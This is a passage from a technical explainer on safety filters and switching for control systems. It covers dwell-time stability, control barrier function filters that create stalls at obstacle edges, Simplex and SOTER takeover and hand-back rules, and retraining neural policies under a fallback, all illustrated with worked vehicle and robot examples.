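The *average dwell time* τa sets the long-run pace, and N0, the chatter bound, allows for occasional bursts. With N0 = 1, the rule is the same as a fixed dwell time. The proof extends the earlier calculation. Over T seconds the value of V changes by at most

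μ^N·e^(−λT) ≤ μ^N0·e^((ln μ/τa − λ)T),

and the exponent is negative whenever τa exceeds ln μ / λ. The bound is therefore the same 11.5 seconds in the example, whatever the size of N0.

A burst still multiplies the whole estimate by μ^N0. If five switches in the example come half a second apart at the worst moments, the distance from zero grows about 250-fold before it starts to shrink. The system is still stable under the theorem, because the state eventually returns to zero. But a machine near a wall would have hit it long before then, so a designer who relies on an average also needs a limit on bursts.

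Della Rossa and Tanwani construct a system that is stable under a certain fixed dwell time but not under an average dwell time of the same length. A designer who uses the exact test for fixed dwell times to find a short safe interval therefore cannot assume that the same interval is safe as an average dwell time.

The theorems also assume that every controller is stable, and an unverified policy may not be. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) notes that slow switching is then not enough, and that the time under the unstable controller needs a limit too. Suppose the capable policy raises its function at a rate of up to η and is active for a share a of the time. Adding up the gains and losses gives the condition

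ln μ/τa + ηa < λ(1 − a).

With μ = 10, λ = 0.2, η = 0.1 and equal time for both controllers, the average dwell time has to exceed 46 seconds. If the capable policy is active more than two thirds of the time, no dwell time satisfies the condition.

Forcing a controller to stay active for a minimum time can be dangerous. Hespanha and Morse warn that a nonlinear system may escape to infinity before that time is up. For example, if a controller produces the motion ẋ = x², a state that starts at 1 reaches infinity after one second, which is before a two-second minimum would allow a switch. In runtime assurance, only the fallback is safe to hold for a minimum time.

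### Controllers with different resting points

So far both controllers have aimed at the same point, but a capable policy and a fallback often aim at different ones. In the docking task, the capable policy aims for the target and the fallback for a parking orbit. Branicky remarks that different resting points appear to be the usual case in switched systems.

The dwell-time proof fails here because no finite μ exists. At the fallback's resting point, the fallback's function is zero and the capable policy's function is positive, so no finite factor bounds the increase when the system switches there. The state also cannot settle, because each switch sends it towards a different point.

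For example, suppose the capable policy drives a vehicle on a straight track towards the 10-metre mark and the fallback drives it towards zero, each at a speed in metres per second equal to the remaining distance in metres. If a timer switches between them every second, the vehicle eventually swings between 2.7 and 7.3 metres. If it switches every three seconds, the vehicle swings between 0.5 and 9.5 metres. A longer dwell time makes the swings larger because each controller gets closer to its own resting point before the other takes over.

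The vehicle still never leaves the stretch between the two resting points, and a weaker guarantee of this kind holds for many switched systems. *Ultimate Boundedness for Switched Systems with Multiple Equilibria Under Disturbances* (Veer and Poulakakis, 2018) studies this guarantee for robots that switch between gaits, each with its own steady motion. It assumes that each controller keeps its error bounded under bounded disturbances, and that the ratio between the Lyapunov functions stays bounded far from the resting points. If switching is slow enough on average, the state eventually stays in a bounded region around all the resting points. The region grows with the disturbances, and even without them it is larger than a single point.

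The word "eventually" matters for safety because, as Veer and Poulakakis show, a state can start inside the region, leave it, and only later return for good. They also prove that the machine never leaves the region if it starts within some smaller set of states. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine starts in this smaller set or that the whole region lies inside the safe set, so a designer has to check both.

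Branicky reaches a similar result by a different method. If every controller brings any two states closer together when held for at least T seconds, the machine approaches a fixed bounded set even when the resting points differ. The two spiralling controllers meet this condition when T exceeds 11.5 seconds, so switching that slowly would keep the state bounded even if their resting points were moved apart. *Dwell time for switched systems with multiple equilibria on a finite time-interval* (2017) describes an ideal set of paths between the resting points and gives a dwell time that keeps the state within any chosen distance of that set.

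Some pairs of controllers need no dwell time. *Sufficient Stability Conditions for a Class of Switched Systems* (2023) examines three controllers that share the matrix [[−1, −1], [1, −1]] but push towards different points. An earlier method could show that the state stays bounded only if switching was slow enough on average, while the new one shows it for any switching. A short calculation confirms this. The shared matrix pulls the state towards zero at a speed equal to its distance from zero, and each constant push has strength √2, so the distance must fall whenever it exceeds √2. When the resting points differ, a common energy function can therefore still prove that the state stays bounded, but nothing stronger.

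### When the capable policy has no known function

A neural policy rarely comes with a Lyapunov function, so there may be no λ or μ to put into the formulas. Researchers now train networks to supply the function. Huang, Li and Yin (2026), in *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, train one function for each controller in a loop.

1. The training program samples states and penalises the functions wherever one fails to be positive, fails to fall under its own controller, or fails to drop at a permitted switch.
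2. A solver then searches the whole region, not just the samples, for a state that breaks one of these conditions.
3. If the solver finds one, the program adds it to the training data and trains again. If none exists, the functions pass.

The search leaves out a small ball around the resting point, where rounding errors would cause false alarms. The guarantee is therefore only that the state ends up inside this ball, not that it reaches the resting point. The guarantee also holds only if the machine stays within the region the solver searched.

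When controller i hands over to controller j, V_j must be strictly lower than V_i in that state. If the same state allowed switches in both directions, each function would have to be lower than the other, which is impossible. Huang and colleagues report that training breaks down when switching is unrestricted, because the conflicting conditions force the functions into similar shapes, so their method allows each type of switch only in its own region of states. A filter with one threshold for both directions does not fit this pattern, but a filter with separate thresholds can.

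The solver also needs equations for the machine under each controller, so the method suits small models better than a large policy that takes camera images as input. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) estimates the equations from recorded data, then trains a controller and its Lyapunov function together and verifies both. A capable policy trained this way could have its own Lyapunov function from the start, but the paper covers only single controllers, so a designer would still have to find μ for the pair.

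The fallback's function V2 gives a guarantee even if the capable policy is a black box. Let controller 1 be the capable policy and controller 2 the fallback, and let the safe set be the ellipse V2 ≤ 1. The fallback takes over when V2 reaches 1 and lowers it from then on. The state therefore never leaves the ellipse, which rules out the runaway in the first example.

The machine may still never come to rest. Suppose the filter returns control when V2 has fallen to 0.9. The fallback takes 0.53 seconds to get there, and the capable policy then pushes V2 back up to 1 in about 0.06 seconds. The state settles into a limit cycle near the edge of the safe set, with a period of about 1.2 seconds. Without the filter, the capable policy would have brought the machine to rest, but only after leaving the ellipse. To ensure that the capable policy can bring the machine to rest without another override,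 the fallback would have to keep control until V2 had fallen to about 0.011, which takes 22.5 seconds.

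## Getting stuck at the edge of the safe set

A filter that corrects commands as little as possible never switches to a second controller, and in continuous operation its command never jumps. It can still stop a machine permanently, because the correction can cancel the motion that would have taken the machine to its goal.

### How the filter finds the smallest correction

Suppose the machine moves according to

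ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where u is the command, f is the motion without any command, and g describes how the command changes it. The capable policy proposes the command k(x). A filter with a control barrier function h accepts only commands that satisfy

∇h · (f + gu) ≥ −γ(h).

The left side is ḣ, so this is the same limit on the fall of h as in the drone filters of Brunke and colleagues. Among the commands that satisfy it, the filter picks the one closest to the proposal:

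minimise (u − k)ᵀG(u − k) subject to ∇h · (f + gu) ≥ −γ(h).

The weight matrix G sets the price of changing each part of the command. If G is the identity matrix, "closest" has its ordinary geometric meaning. A problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints is a *quadratic program*, and with a single constraint it has an explicit solution. Let

η = ∇h · (f + gk) + γ(h)

be the room that the proposal leaves. If η is zero or positive, the proposal passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter applies

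u = k − η·G⁻¹gᵀ∇h / (∇hᵀgG⁻¹gᵀ∇h).

The correction starts at zero and grows in proportion to the shortfall, so the command changes smoothly as the machine approaches the edge. If a vehicle's command is its velocity and G is the identity, the filter removes only as much of the motion towards the obstacle as necessary and leaves the sideways motion unchanged.

### Where the new resting points lie

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, study a policy that would bring the machine to its goal from any starting point without a filter. They prove that every resting point the filter adds, called an *undesired equilibrium*, lies on the edge of the safe set.

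1. The policy alone stops only at the goal, so at any other resting point the filter must be correcting the command.
2. Whenever the filter corrects, it uses its whole allowance, so ḣ = −γ(h).
3. A machine at rest has ḣ = 0. Therefore γ(h) = 0, which happens only where h = 0.

At such a point the proposed motion and the correction cancel:

f + gk = δ·gG⁻¹gᵀ∇h for some δ < 0.

For the velocity-controlled vehicle, this means the policy is steering straight at the wall. The function γ does not appear in the equation, so using it to make the filter gentler or stricter cannot move or remove an undesired equilibrium. Choosing another h for the same safe set only rescales δ.

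Here the executed command is constant and the motors are quiet, whereas the chattering vehicle at its 9-metre threshold also stood still on average but kept reversing its motors. A log would show continuous correction, with no violations or switching.

An undesired equilibrium matters much more if it is stable, because the machine moves toward it from anywhere nearby and gets stuck. Hardly any path ends at a *saddle*, which attracts the machine along one line but pushes it away on either side of that line.

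### One disc and two policies

A vehicle on a plane has its goal at the origin, and its command is its velocity. A disc of radius 1 metre, centred at (3, 0), blocks the direct route from the right. The barrier function is h = (x − 3)² + y² − 1, and G is the identity.

In the first case, the policy proposes the velocity (−x, −y), which points at the goal. At (4, 0), the point of the disc farthest from the goal, the proposal is (−4, 0). The filter must block any motion into the disc, so it adds (4, 0) and the vehicle stops. At (2, 0), on the near side, the proposal points away from the disc, so the filter does nothing.

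To see what happens next to (4, 0), describe the edge by the angle θ around the disc's centre, so that the vehicle is at (3 + cos θ, sin θ). For a proposal (−x, −ay), the sideways part that survives the filter moves the vehicle along the edge at

θ̇ = sin θ · (3 − (a − 1)cos θ).

With a = 1 this is 3 sin θ. θ moves away from zero on both sides, so (4, 0) is a saddle. A vehicle that touches the disc one degree off the axis slides round and leaves it after 1.7 seconds, and one that touches it a thousandth of a degree off takes 4.0 seconds. Only a vehicle that starts exactly on the axis behind the disc stays stuck for ever.

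Now let the policy propose (−x, −5y). It still reaches the goal from every start when there is no disc, and it corrects vertical errors five times as fast as horizontal ones. The speed along the edge becomes

θ̇ = sin θ · (3 − 4cos θ).

The bracket is about −1 near the axis, so the angle shrinks and (4, 0) is a trap. The bracket is zero where cos θ = 3/4, about 41 degrees on either side of the axis. Those two points, (3.75, ±0.66), are saddles at the ends of the stretch of edge that leads into the trap.

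Vehicles get stuck from a large region of starting positions. The filter pushes only directly away from the disc's centre, so it never changes θ. Every vehicle that starts behind the disc and within 41 degrees of the axis, as seen from the centre, therefore ends at (4, 0), whatever γ is. The region is even wider if γ is steep enough for the filter to act only close to the disc. At x = 8 it then extends about 29 metres to either side of the axis, because the policy brings the vehicle close to the axis long before it reaches the disc.

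| Proposed velocity | Resting points on the disc | A vehicle from (8, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (−x, −y) | Saddle at (4, 0) | Reaches the goal |
| (−x, −5y) | Trap at (4, 0), saddles at (3.75, ±0.66) | Stops at (4, 0) |
| (−5x, −y) | Saddle at (4, 0) | Reaches the goal |

The last two policies settle at the same two rates, 1 and 5, but along different axes, so without a filter they look equally good. Mestres and colleagues prove that, for obstacles of this kind and any two negative rates, one fully controllable policy with those rates has a trap at the disc and another has only a saddle. The usual stability check of the policy alone therefore cannot show whether adding the filter will create a trap.

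In this example, the trap appears once a exceeds 1 + d/r, where d is the distance from the goal to the disc's centre and r is its radius. The limit here is 4, and a larger disc at the same distance would lower it.

### How many traps to expect

Mestres and colleagues count the undesired equilibria on a plane, assuming that each is either a saddle or stable (a trap). If the unsafe region is a single bounded obstacle, there is always one more saddle than there are traps. The disc, for example, had one saddle and no traps in the first case, and two saddles and one trap in the second. If instead the safe set is bounded and in one piece, there are equal numbers of saddles and traps, and there may be none of either.

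A machine can get stuck even with no obstacle between it and the goal. In one example, the safe set is a round area of radius √10 that contains the goal. Without the filter, the policy always brings the vehicle back to the goal, but from some starting points it swings wide first. At (3, 3), on the edge of the safe set, the policy proposes the velocity (9, 3), which points straight out of the area. The filter blocks this motion, so the vehicle stays at (3, 3) instead of returning to the goal.

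Machines with fewer independent commands than state variables, which engineers call *underactuated*, are less prone to traps in the simplest planar cases. With one command, linear motion and a round obstacle, the only undesired equilibrium is a saddle. This advantage disappears with other obstacle shapes. In one example, every point along a flat stretch of edge, one unit long, is a resting point. In another, the obstacle is a cup that opens away from the goal, with a trap inside. No linear policy that stabilises the machine removes that trap, though a nonlinear one might.

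A filtered machine could also circle forever instead of coming to rest. In two dimensions, a linear γ with a steep enough slope prevents this, so every bounded path ends at a resting point. In three dimensions, no choice of γ guarantees this. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0) and a policy that rotates around the x-axis while approaching the goal slowly along the axis and six times as fast perpendicular to it. Whatever h and γ the designer chooses, one filtered path circles on the ball's surface at x = 2.4, completing a loop every 6.3 seconds.

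This is the disc example rotated about its axis, so the two saddles become a ring. A calculation like the one for the disc shows that the ring repels nearby trajectories, so a real vehicle would not circle there for long. It would either pass the ball or get trapped at (3, 0, 0).

### Why machines hug the edge

Even a vehicle that gets past the disc usually does so right at its edge. One reason is that the filter makes the smallest correction allowed, which is the one that keeps the least distance from the disc. While the filter corrects, ḣ = −γ(h), so with a linear γ the remaining room shrinks exponentially towards zero.

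The other reason is the policy's objective. The shortest route from (6, 0) to the goal is 6.34 metres long. It runs straight to the disc, follows the edge for 0.68 metres and then runs straight to the goal. A route that keeps 20 centimetres away from the disc is 6.49 metres long. A policy that minimises distance therefore saves 15 centimetres by touching the disc, and nothing in its objective rewards staying clear. When the best unconstrained route crosses an obstacle, the best permitted route tends to run along the obstacle's edge.

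A vehicle at the edge of the safe set has no margin for error. If its position sensor can be off by 3 centimetres, it may be 3 centimetres inside the disc when it measures its distance as zero. Errors in the model add to this. Let h now be the distance to the disc in metres, let γ(h) = 2h, and suppose an unmodelled current carries the vehicle towards the disc at 0.1 m/s. Then the true rate of change is ḣ = −2h − 0.1, and the vehicle settles at h = −0.05, 5 centimetres inside the disc.

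A steeper γ reduces that error. With γ(h) = 10h, the vehicle settles only 1 centimetre inside the boundary. But the filter then waits until a vehicle approaching at 1 m/s is 10 centimetres from the boundary, rather than 50, before slowing it. The initial braking rises from 2 to 10 m/s², which is harder than many vehicles can brake.

The usual protection is a buffer around the obstacle. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) added a buffer of about 4 centimetres around a ball in their humanoid trials to allow for differences between the simulation and the real robot. They also note that sampling, model error and occasionally relaxing a constraint can still allow violations while the filter is running.

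A buffer moves the edge without changing how the machine behaves there, and it can create a trap. With the policy (−x, −3.8y), the original disc has only a saddle, because 3.8 is below the limit of 4. A 20-centimetre buffer increases the effective radius to 1.2 metres and lowers the limit to 3.5. Because 3.8 is now above the limit, the point on the axis becomes stable, and the vehicle that used to get past the disc stops behind it. A team that adds a buffer after testing therefore has to check for traps again.

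### When the barrier holds but the machine still fails

A barrier function limits only some of the machine's variables, and the others may run away while h stays positive. Take a robot that balances on two wheels near the edge of a platform. Let p be the position of its wheels, and let b be the balance point, where the wheels would have to be for the robot to come to rest upright. The balance point moves away from the wheels, so the wheels have to overtake it to bring it back. In convenient units,

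ḃ = b − p and ṗ = u.

The policy u = 4b − 3p keeps the robot upright. The platform ends at p = 1, so the filter uses h = 1 − p. The robot starts with p = 0 and b = 0.9.

Without the filter, if the floor extends far enough, the wheels roll out to 1.32, the balance point turns back at 1.09, and the robot recovers. The filter keeps the wheels from passing 1, but the balance point still does. From then on, b − p is positive for every permitted wheel position, so the robot falls over with its wheels still on the platform.

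Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, analyse this kind of failure. They split the machine into the part that h and its derivatives describe and the *internal state* that is left over, which is b in this case. Control theorists call a system *minimum phase* if its internal state settles when a controller holds the chosen output at zero. A safety filter does not hold h at zero. It only keeps h from becoming negative, so h acts on the internal state as an input that can push in one direction only. For the robot,

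d(b − 1)/dt = (b − 1) + h, with h ≥ 0.

If b is above 1, any positive h makes matters worse. Choi and colleagues define new minimum-phase conditions that account for this one-sided push. Some nonlinear machines can meet them because the push stabilises the internal state. A linear machine with one command meets them only if its internal state is stable on its own.

Under these conditions, with a fast enough γ and a few further assumptions, some permitted command keeps the whole state bounded. But the filter may not choose that command, because its choice depends on what the capable policy proposes.

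*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives tests for linear machines with one flat limit, which a designer can run before building anything. While the filter is active, the machine follows a linear law with its own matrix. If that matrix has a positive real eigenvalue, some paths run off to infinity along the edge. If it is invertible and has an odd number of positive real eigenvalues, there is also an undesired equilibrium. The balancing robot's matrix has the eigenvalues 1 and minus the slope of γ, so the robot fails both tests, and its undesired equilibrium is at p = b = 1.

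With a single command, neither result depends on the policy's gains, on γ or on G, so retraining the policy can't fix such a machine. The designer has to change the limit or the hardware. The earlier paper by Mestres, Chen and colleagues has a related result that for every underactuated linear machine, there is some flat limit under which the state grows without bound from certain starting points, whatever the controller.

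The 2026 paper also gives a test that can show a filtered machine will reach its goal from every safe start. It treats the machine as a switched system with two modes, filter off and filter on, and the machine passes if a single quadratic energy function decreases in both. Software can search for policy gains that pass. The team applied this method to the roll control of a mid-size aircraft at 25,000 feet with a roll-rate limit of 0.4 radians per second, and the standard optimal controller they started from already passed. Failing the test proves little by itself. The paper describes two machines with a growing oscillation in the filter-on mode, one of which always reaches its goal while the other runs away.

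### Why some start must fail

No continuous rule that depends only on the present position can avoid the disc and reach the goal from every start, so the saddle behind the disc was not a flaw in the policy (−x, −y). Mestres and colleagues take this from a 1987 result by the roboticist Koditschek, which can be explained with a rubber band.

A closed loop of starting points around the disc stays unbroken as the points move, because they all follow the same continuous rule. If every start led to the goal, the whole loop would eventually lie in a small patch around the goal, clear of the disc. But a loop around the disc cannot move clear of it without crossing it or breaking, so at least one start must never reach the goal.

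The argument covers every continuous policy and filter, including neural networks of any size. With a single obstacle, the best possible result is one saddle point, which traps the vehicle from almost no starting points. A small nudge from noise can free the vehicle from the saddle point, but to escape the second policy's trap it would have to be pushed 0.72 metres along the edge.

### Tuning the policy and the filter together

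A designer can often avoid traps, though not the last saddle, by changing the policy k or the weights G, since both appear in the equation for undesired equilibria. In the disc example with the policy (−x, −5y), if the filter penalizes vertical changes less than horizontal ones, its correction has a larger vertical part, which pushes the vehicle away from the axis. When the vertical weight is below 0.8 times the horizontal weight, this push is stronger than the policy's pull towards the axis, and the trap becomes a saddle.

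*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. The program adjusts the policy's gains, the weights G and the slope of γ together. In each round it simulates the filtered vehicle from 512 random starts, penalizes distance from the goal both along the way and at the end, and changes the settings to reduce the penalty. After every step, the policy is still stable on its own, so an engineer can stop the search at any time and have a usable controller. The group tested the method on three planar problems.

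| Problem | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Round safe area | One trap and one other undesired equilibrium | None observed |
| One round obstacle | One trap | No trap, apparently one unstable point |
| Five elliptical obstacles in a box | Three traps and one unstable point | Only unstable points |

In the second problem, the count for planar systems implies that the original trap had two saddles beside it. Chen and colleagues mention only the trap, probably because almost no path ends at a saddle, so a plot of paths hardly shows it. The results after tuning come from sampled starts, so they could likewise miss a small trap between the samples.

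The method also applies only to linear machines and linear policies, and all three tests used the simplest vehicle, one whose command directly sets its velocity. It would not help with the cup-shaped obstacle, where every linear policy has a trap.

Another popular remedy adds a second constraint to the quadratic program, requiring an energy function to fall at every step so that the machine keeps making progress. At (4, 0) the two constraints conflict, because the machine must move left to make progress and the safety constraint doesn't allow it. Choi and colleagues note that designers usually relax the progress constraint then, which brings the stall back. Mestres and colleagues add that these combined designs can also create resting points inside the safe set, where the plain filter has none.

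### Committing to a side

To reach the goal from every start, the controller has to break one of the assumptions behind the rubber-band argument. It could use a discontinuous rule, such as passing above the disc if y is zero or positive and below it otherwise. This works from every start in theory, but a vehicle near the axis with a noisy sensor may read a positive y at one moment and a negative one at the next, and switch sides each time. The two commands largely cancel, so the vehicle drifts towards the disc.

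The controller can solve this by storing its current choice, "above" or "below". In "above" mode it steers for a waypoint at (3, 1.5) and then for the goal. In "below" mode it uses (3, −1.5) as the waypoint instead. While the vehicle is behind the disc, the controller changes from "above" to "below" only if y falls under −0.3, and back only if y exceeds 0.3. A sensor error of 3 centimetres can no longer reverse a choice, because each mode moves the vehicle away from the line at which the controller would switch.

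This rule is a form of hysteresis, and the topological argument doesn't apply to it because position alone no longer determines the motion. Two vehicles at the same point may go opposite ways if they have stored different choices. The band of starting points splits where the stored choice changes from one side to the other, and vehicles from both halves can then reach the goal.

The filter cannot make these choices by itself, because its constraint describes how close the obstacle is and in which direction, but not which way around it is open. Somebody has to provide the waypoints, which requires a map of the obstacle, and with several obstacles the number of combinations grows quickly. The vehicle can also commit to the wrong side. If a wall closes the upper passage, a vehicle in the "above" mode will press against it for as long as y stays above −0.3, so the controller must also detect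 when the vehicle has stopped making progress and try the other side.

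## Separate thresholds for taking over and handing back

The rule that keeps a vehicle on one side of a disc works because the controller stores its last decision. A switching rule can use the same kind of memory to determine when the fallback returns control to the capable policy.

Early Simplex designs could not automatically return control to the capable policy. If the policy issued an *unrecoverable* command, one leading to a state in which the fallback could no longer guarantee safety, the system disabled the policy until someone re-enabled it by hand, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues report in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. That suits a factory, where an engineer is testing an upgrade and can investigate the fault. A drone or rover usually has nobody nearby, so one brief alarm would leave the fallback in control for the rest of the mission.

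### Two thresholds at the wall

In the earlier example, a vehicle drives at 1 m/s towards a wall at 10 metres, and a fallback reverses it at 2 m/s whenever it is at 9 metres or beyond. If the fallback instead keeps control until the vehicle is back at 8 metres, reversing takes half a second and driving forward again takes one second, so the cycle lasts 1.5 seconds instead of 0.3. A gap of g metres between the two thresholds gives a cycle of 1.5g seconds, so the designer can set how often the controllers switch by choosing the gap.

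The motor now reverses 4,800 times an hour instead of 24,000, but the vehicle still drives back and forth, covering 4.8 kilometres an hour, and never reaches its goal at 9.5 metres. Hysteresis has reduced the chattering, but the policy and the fallback still have conflicting aims. The goal lies beyond the takeover threshold, so every time control returns to the policy, another override follows, wherever the designer puts the return threshold.

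Moving the takeover threshold from 9 metres to 9.8 metres would let the capable policy park at 9.5 metres without an override. With ten checks a second, the vehicle overshoots by less than 10 centimetres, so the fallback would still stop it before the wall. If the takeover threshold has to stay at 9 metres, the goal must change instead.

The gap between the thresholds must be large enough that sensor noise alone cannot switch the controllers back and forth. Suppose the fallback takes over when the reading rises to a and hands back when it falls to b, and the sensor can be wrong by up to ε in either direction. A vehicle standing still at x produces readings between x − ε and x + ε, so noise can trigger both switches only if a − b ≤ 2ε. The gap must therefore exceed 2ε, or 6 centimetres for an error of up to 3 centimetres. With the same error and a one-metre gap, the vehicle has to travel at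 least 94 centimetres between one switch and the next.

A gap between the thresholds does not prevent the false alarm itself. If the capable policy has parked the vehicle at 8.98 metres, a reading above 9 still triggers the fallback, which now reverses the vehicle by almost a metre instead of 20 centimetres. A wide gap therefore makes false alarms rarer but makes the vehicle reverse further each time. To avoid them altogether, the capable policy has to park more than ε short of the takeover threshold.

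### Why only the fallback should have a minimum time

A timer can replace the second threshold. If the fallback must keep control for at least half a second, it moves the vehicle from 9 metres to 8, exactly as before.

If the capable policy had to keep control for t seconds instead, it could carry the vehicle t metres past the threshold, and one second would use up the whole margin to the wall. Making the fallback keep control for t seconds only reduces performance, because the vehicle loses t seconds while reversing and another 2t seconds regaining the lost ground.

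Holding only the fallback is still enough to limit the average switching rate. If each of its turns lasts at least τ seconds, successive takeovers are at least τ seconds apart, and so are successive returns. A period of length T therefore contains at most 1 + T/τ of each, which makes

N ≤ 2 + T/(τ/2)

switches in total. This is an average dwell time of τ/2, however briefly the capable policy acts. The two spiralling controllers needed an average dwell time above 11.5 seconds, so their fallback would need a minimum hold of just over 23 seconds. The two switches at the ends of each hold can multiply the energy function by ten each, and at a decay rate of 0.2 it takes ln 100 / 0.2 = 23 seconds to cancel a hundredfold increase.

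Like the earlier theorems, this guarantee applies only if the capable policy is stable, and it doesn't ensure that the hold is sensible for a particular task. For example, a 23-second hold at the wall would make the vehicle reverse 46 metres.

### A common test that is unsafe

After every return, the machine depends on the forward test again. Miller and colleagues use a three-state counterexample (home, corridor and crash) to show why simulating the capable policy instead of the fallback is not a safe test.

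1. At home, the fallback stays where it is, while the capable policy moves to the corridor.
2. In the corridor, both controllers lead to the crash.
3. A test that looks one step ahead from home finds only the corridor, which breaks no rule, so it lets the capable policy continue. The next step is a crash whichever controller acts.

A longer simulation does not solve the problem, because for any fixed look-ahead, some corridor is long enough that the simulation does not reach the crash until the fallback can no longer prevent it. The car from the first section is 24 metres from the wall and already unable to stop in time, but it would pass a one-second simulation, which covers only 20 metres. Miller and colleagues also found violations with filters that looked ahead in this way, in simulated scenarios where one vehicle follows another.

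The test from the first section fixes this by letting the capable policy act only if its next state lies in a safe set that the fallback never leaves. Here that *recoverable* set contains only home, so the fallback stays in control and the crash never happens.

This repair can rule out safe behaviour. Suppose the capable policy returns home from the corridor, but the fallback still crashes there. Using the capable policy forever would then be safe, but the recoverable-set test would never allow it to start. If each step under the capable policy earns a reward of 1 and rewards are discounted by 1% per step, the capable policy alone would earn a total of 100, while the filtered system would earn 0.

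### Returning only from an inner region

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) is a programming framework for robots with a built-in rule for returning control. The programmer defines a safe region and a smaller "safer" region inside it. A monitor runs every Δ seconds and applies three rules.

1. If the capable policy is active and any possible sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ, the fallback takes over.
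2. If the fallback is active and the robot is in the safer region, the capable policy returns.
3. In all other cases, the active controller continues.

The first rule looks two periods ahead so that the fallback runs at least once before the robot can leave the safe region. The design must also meet three conditions. First, the fallback must keep the robot in the safe region forever. Second, from anywhere in that region, the fallback must bring the robot to the safer region in finite time and keep it there for at least Δ. Third, if the robot starts in the safer region, no controller must be able to take it out of the safe region within 2Δ. The second condition, which the safety proof does not need, guarantees that the capable policy will get control back. The third guarantees that it then keeps control for at least one period.

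One period is a weak guarantee. Suppose the vehicle's monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, no command can exceed 1 m/s towards the wall, and the safe region ends just before 10 metres. The fallback takes over at 9.8 metres or beyond. A safer region that extends to 9.79 metres meets all the conditions, because from there the vehicle can reach at most 9.99 metres in 0.2 seconds. But if the capable policy aims for 9.9 metres, the vehicle moves from 9.79 to 9.89, back to 9.69, and forward to 9.79 again. It switches 6.7 times a second, as it did with a single threshold. Ending the safer region at 8.8 metres would lengthen the cycle from 0.3 to 1.8 seconds.

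Desai and colleagues note that a larger safer region gives the capable policy more time in control but can cause more switching, and they leave the choice of size to the programmer.

The case study is a surveillance drone. An off-the-shelf flight controller, told to visit four points in turn, overshot at high speed and flew into obstacles. In the protected version, the capable controller runs every 10 milliseconds, the fallback every 60 and the monitor every 150. The team tested the protected software in simulation and on a real drone, including with deliberately inserted bugs, and found that it kept the drone safe. The proof rules out a switch back to the fallback only for the first 150 milliseconds after the capable controller regains control, so less frequent switching depends on how much room the programmer leaves between the regions.

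### Predicting the next override, and retraining the policy

The rules in SOTER account for every command the capable policy could give, so they are safe for any policy but cautious. Phan and colleagues use the actual policy, a neural network, to decide when to return control. One of their two return rules simulates the network for a fixed number of steps and returns control if no forward switch would occur. The other returns control when the machine is far enough from the switching boundary.

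They used the distance rule on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among twelve round obstacles. The rover moves at up to 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s². The fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 21 centimetres plus the braking distance, a total of 41 centimetres at full speed. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away. The rover covers the extra 40 centimetres in five steps at full speed.

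The fallback stops the rover, then picks a safe direction at random and drives that way until it has enough room. The vehicle at the wall, by contrast, backs up along the path it came in on and ends up in the same situation again. A random direction gives the rover a new starting point, which probably makes repeated overrides less likely.

The system also keeps training the policy while the fallback is in control. The network runs in *shadow mode*, proposing commands that the system does not execute. A simulator calculates where each proposed command would have led, and the learning algorithm updates the network from the result. The reward is −20,000 points for a command that would have triggered the fallback and +10,000 for one that would have reached the target.

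The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. It was in control for 70,974 steps, or about 16 seconds per affected run, and each step produced one update. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the fallback from the same 1,000 starting points at four stages of retraining. Each test run ended when the rover reached the target, when it would have triggered the fallback, or after 500 steps.

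| Updates | Reached the target | Would have triggered the fallback | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 865 | 100 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 872 | 79 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 907 | 43 | 50 |
| 71,000 | 970 | 8 | 22 |

The network became safer before it became much better at the task. After 50,000 updates, 57 fewer runs would have triggered the fallback, but only 42 more reached the target, and the other 15 ran out of time. The final network was better in every column. Another three million samples of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because retraining concentrated on situations the rover met. The obstacles stayed in the same places, so the numbers do not measure how well the improvement would carry over to a new course.

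The simulation rule was also tested on an artificial pancreas, again in simulation. Too much insulin is dangerous and cannot be removed once delivered, so the fallback switches the pump off. The team deliberately undertrained the network. The rule returned control to it if a simulation of ten time units showed no new switch to the fallback. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Without the fallback, the original network reached an unrecoverable state from all 1,000 test starts, while the retrained network never did.

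Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, replace the simulation with a short formula. If h is a barrier function and η the length of a step, control can return when

h ≥ m·η·|ḣ|,

which means that h would take at least m steps to reach zero at its present rate. Each variable must also be far enough from its operating limits to stay within them for m steps. The weakness is that the present rate is the rate under the fallback. If the fallback has brought the machine to rest, ḣ is zero and the first condition holds at any distance from danger, leaving only the second to delay the return. Damare and colleagues call their rule heuristic. A version based on the fastest possible change would guarantee m steps without another override, but it could leave the fallback in control longer than necessary.

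The return rule can be a heuristic because safety depends on the forward test. If the capable policy returns too early, the fallback takes over again, which adds an extra switch. In a trial of the forward test on a small power grid, a controller steadily raised the voltage. The fallback took over after 127.4 steps on average, about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have exceeded its limit. The trained neural controller never triggered the fallback in its performance tests, so those tests did not exercise the return rule.

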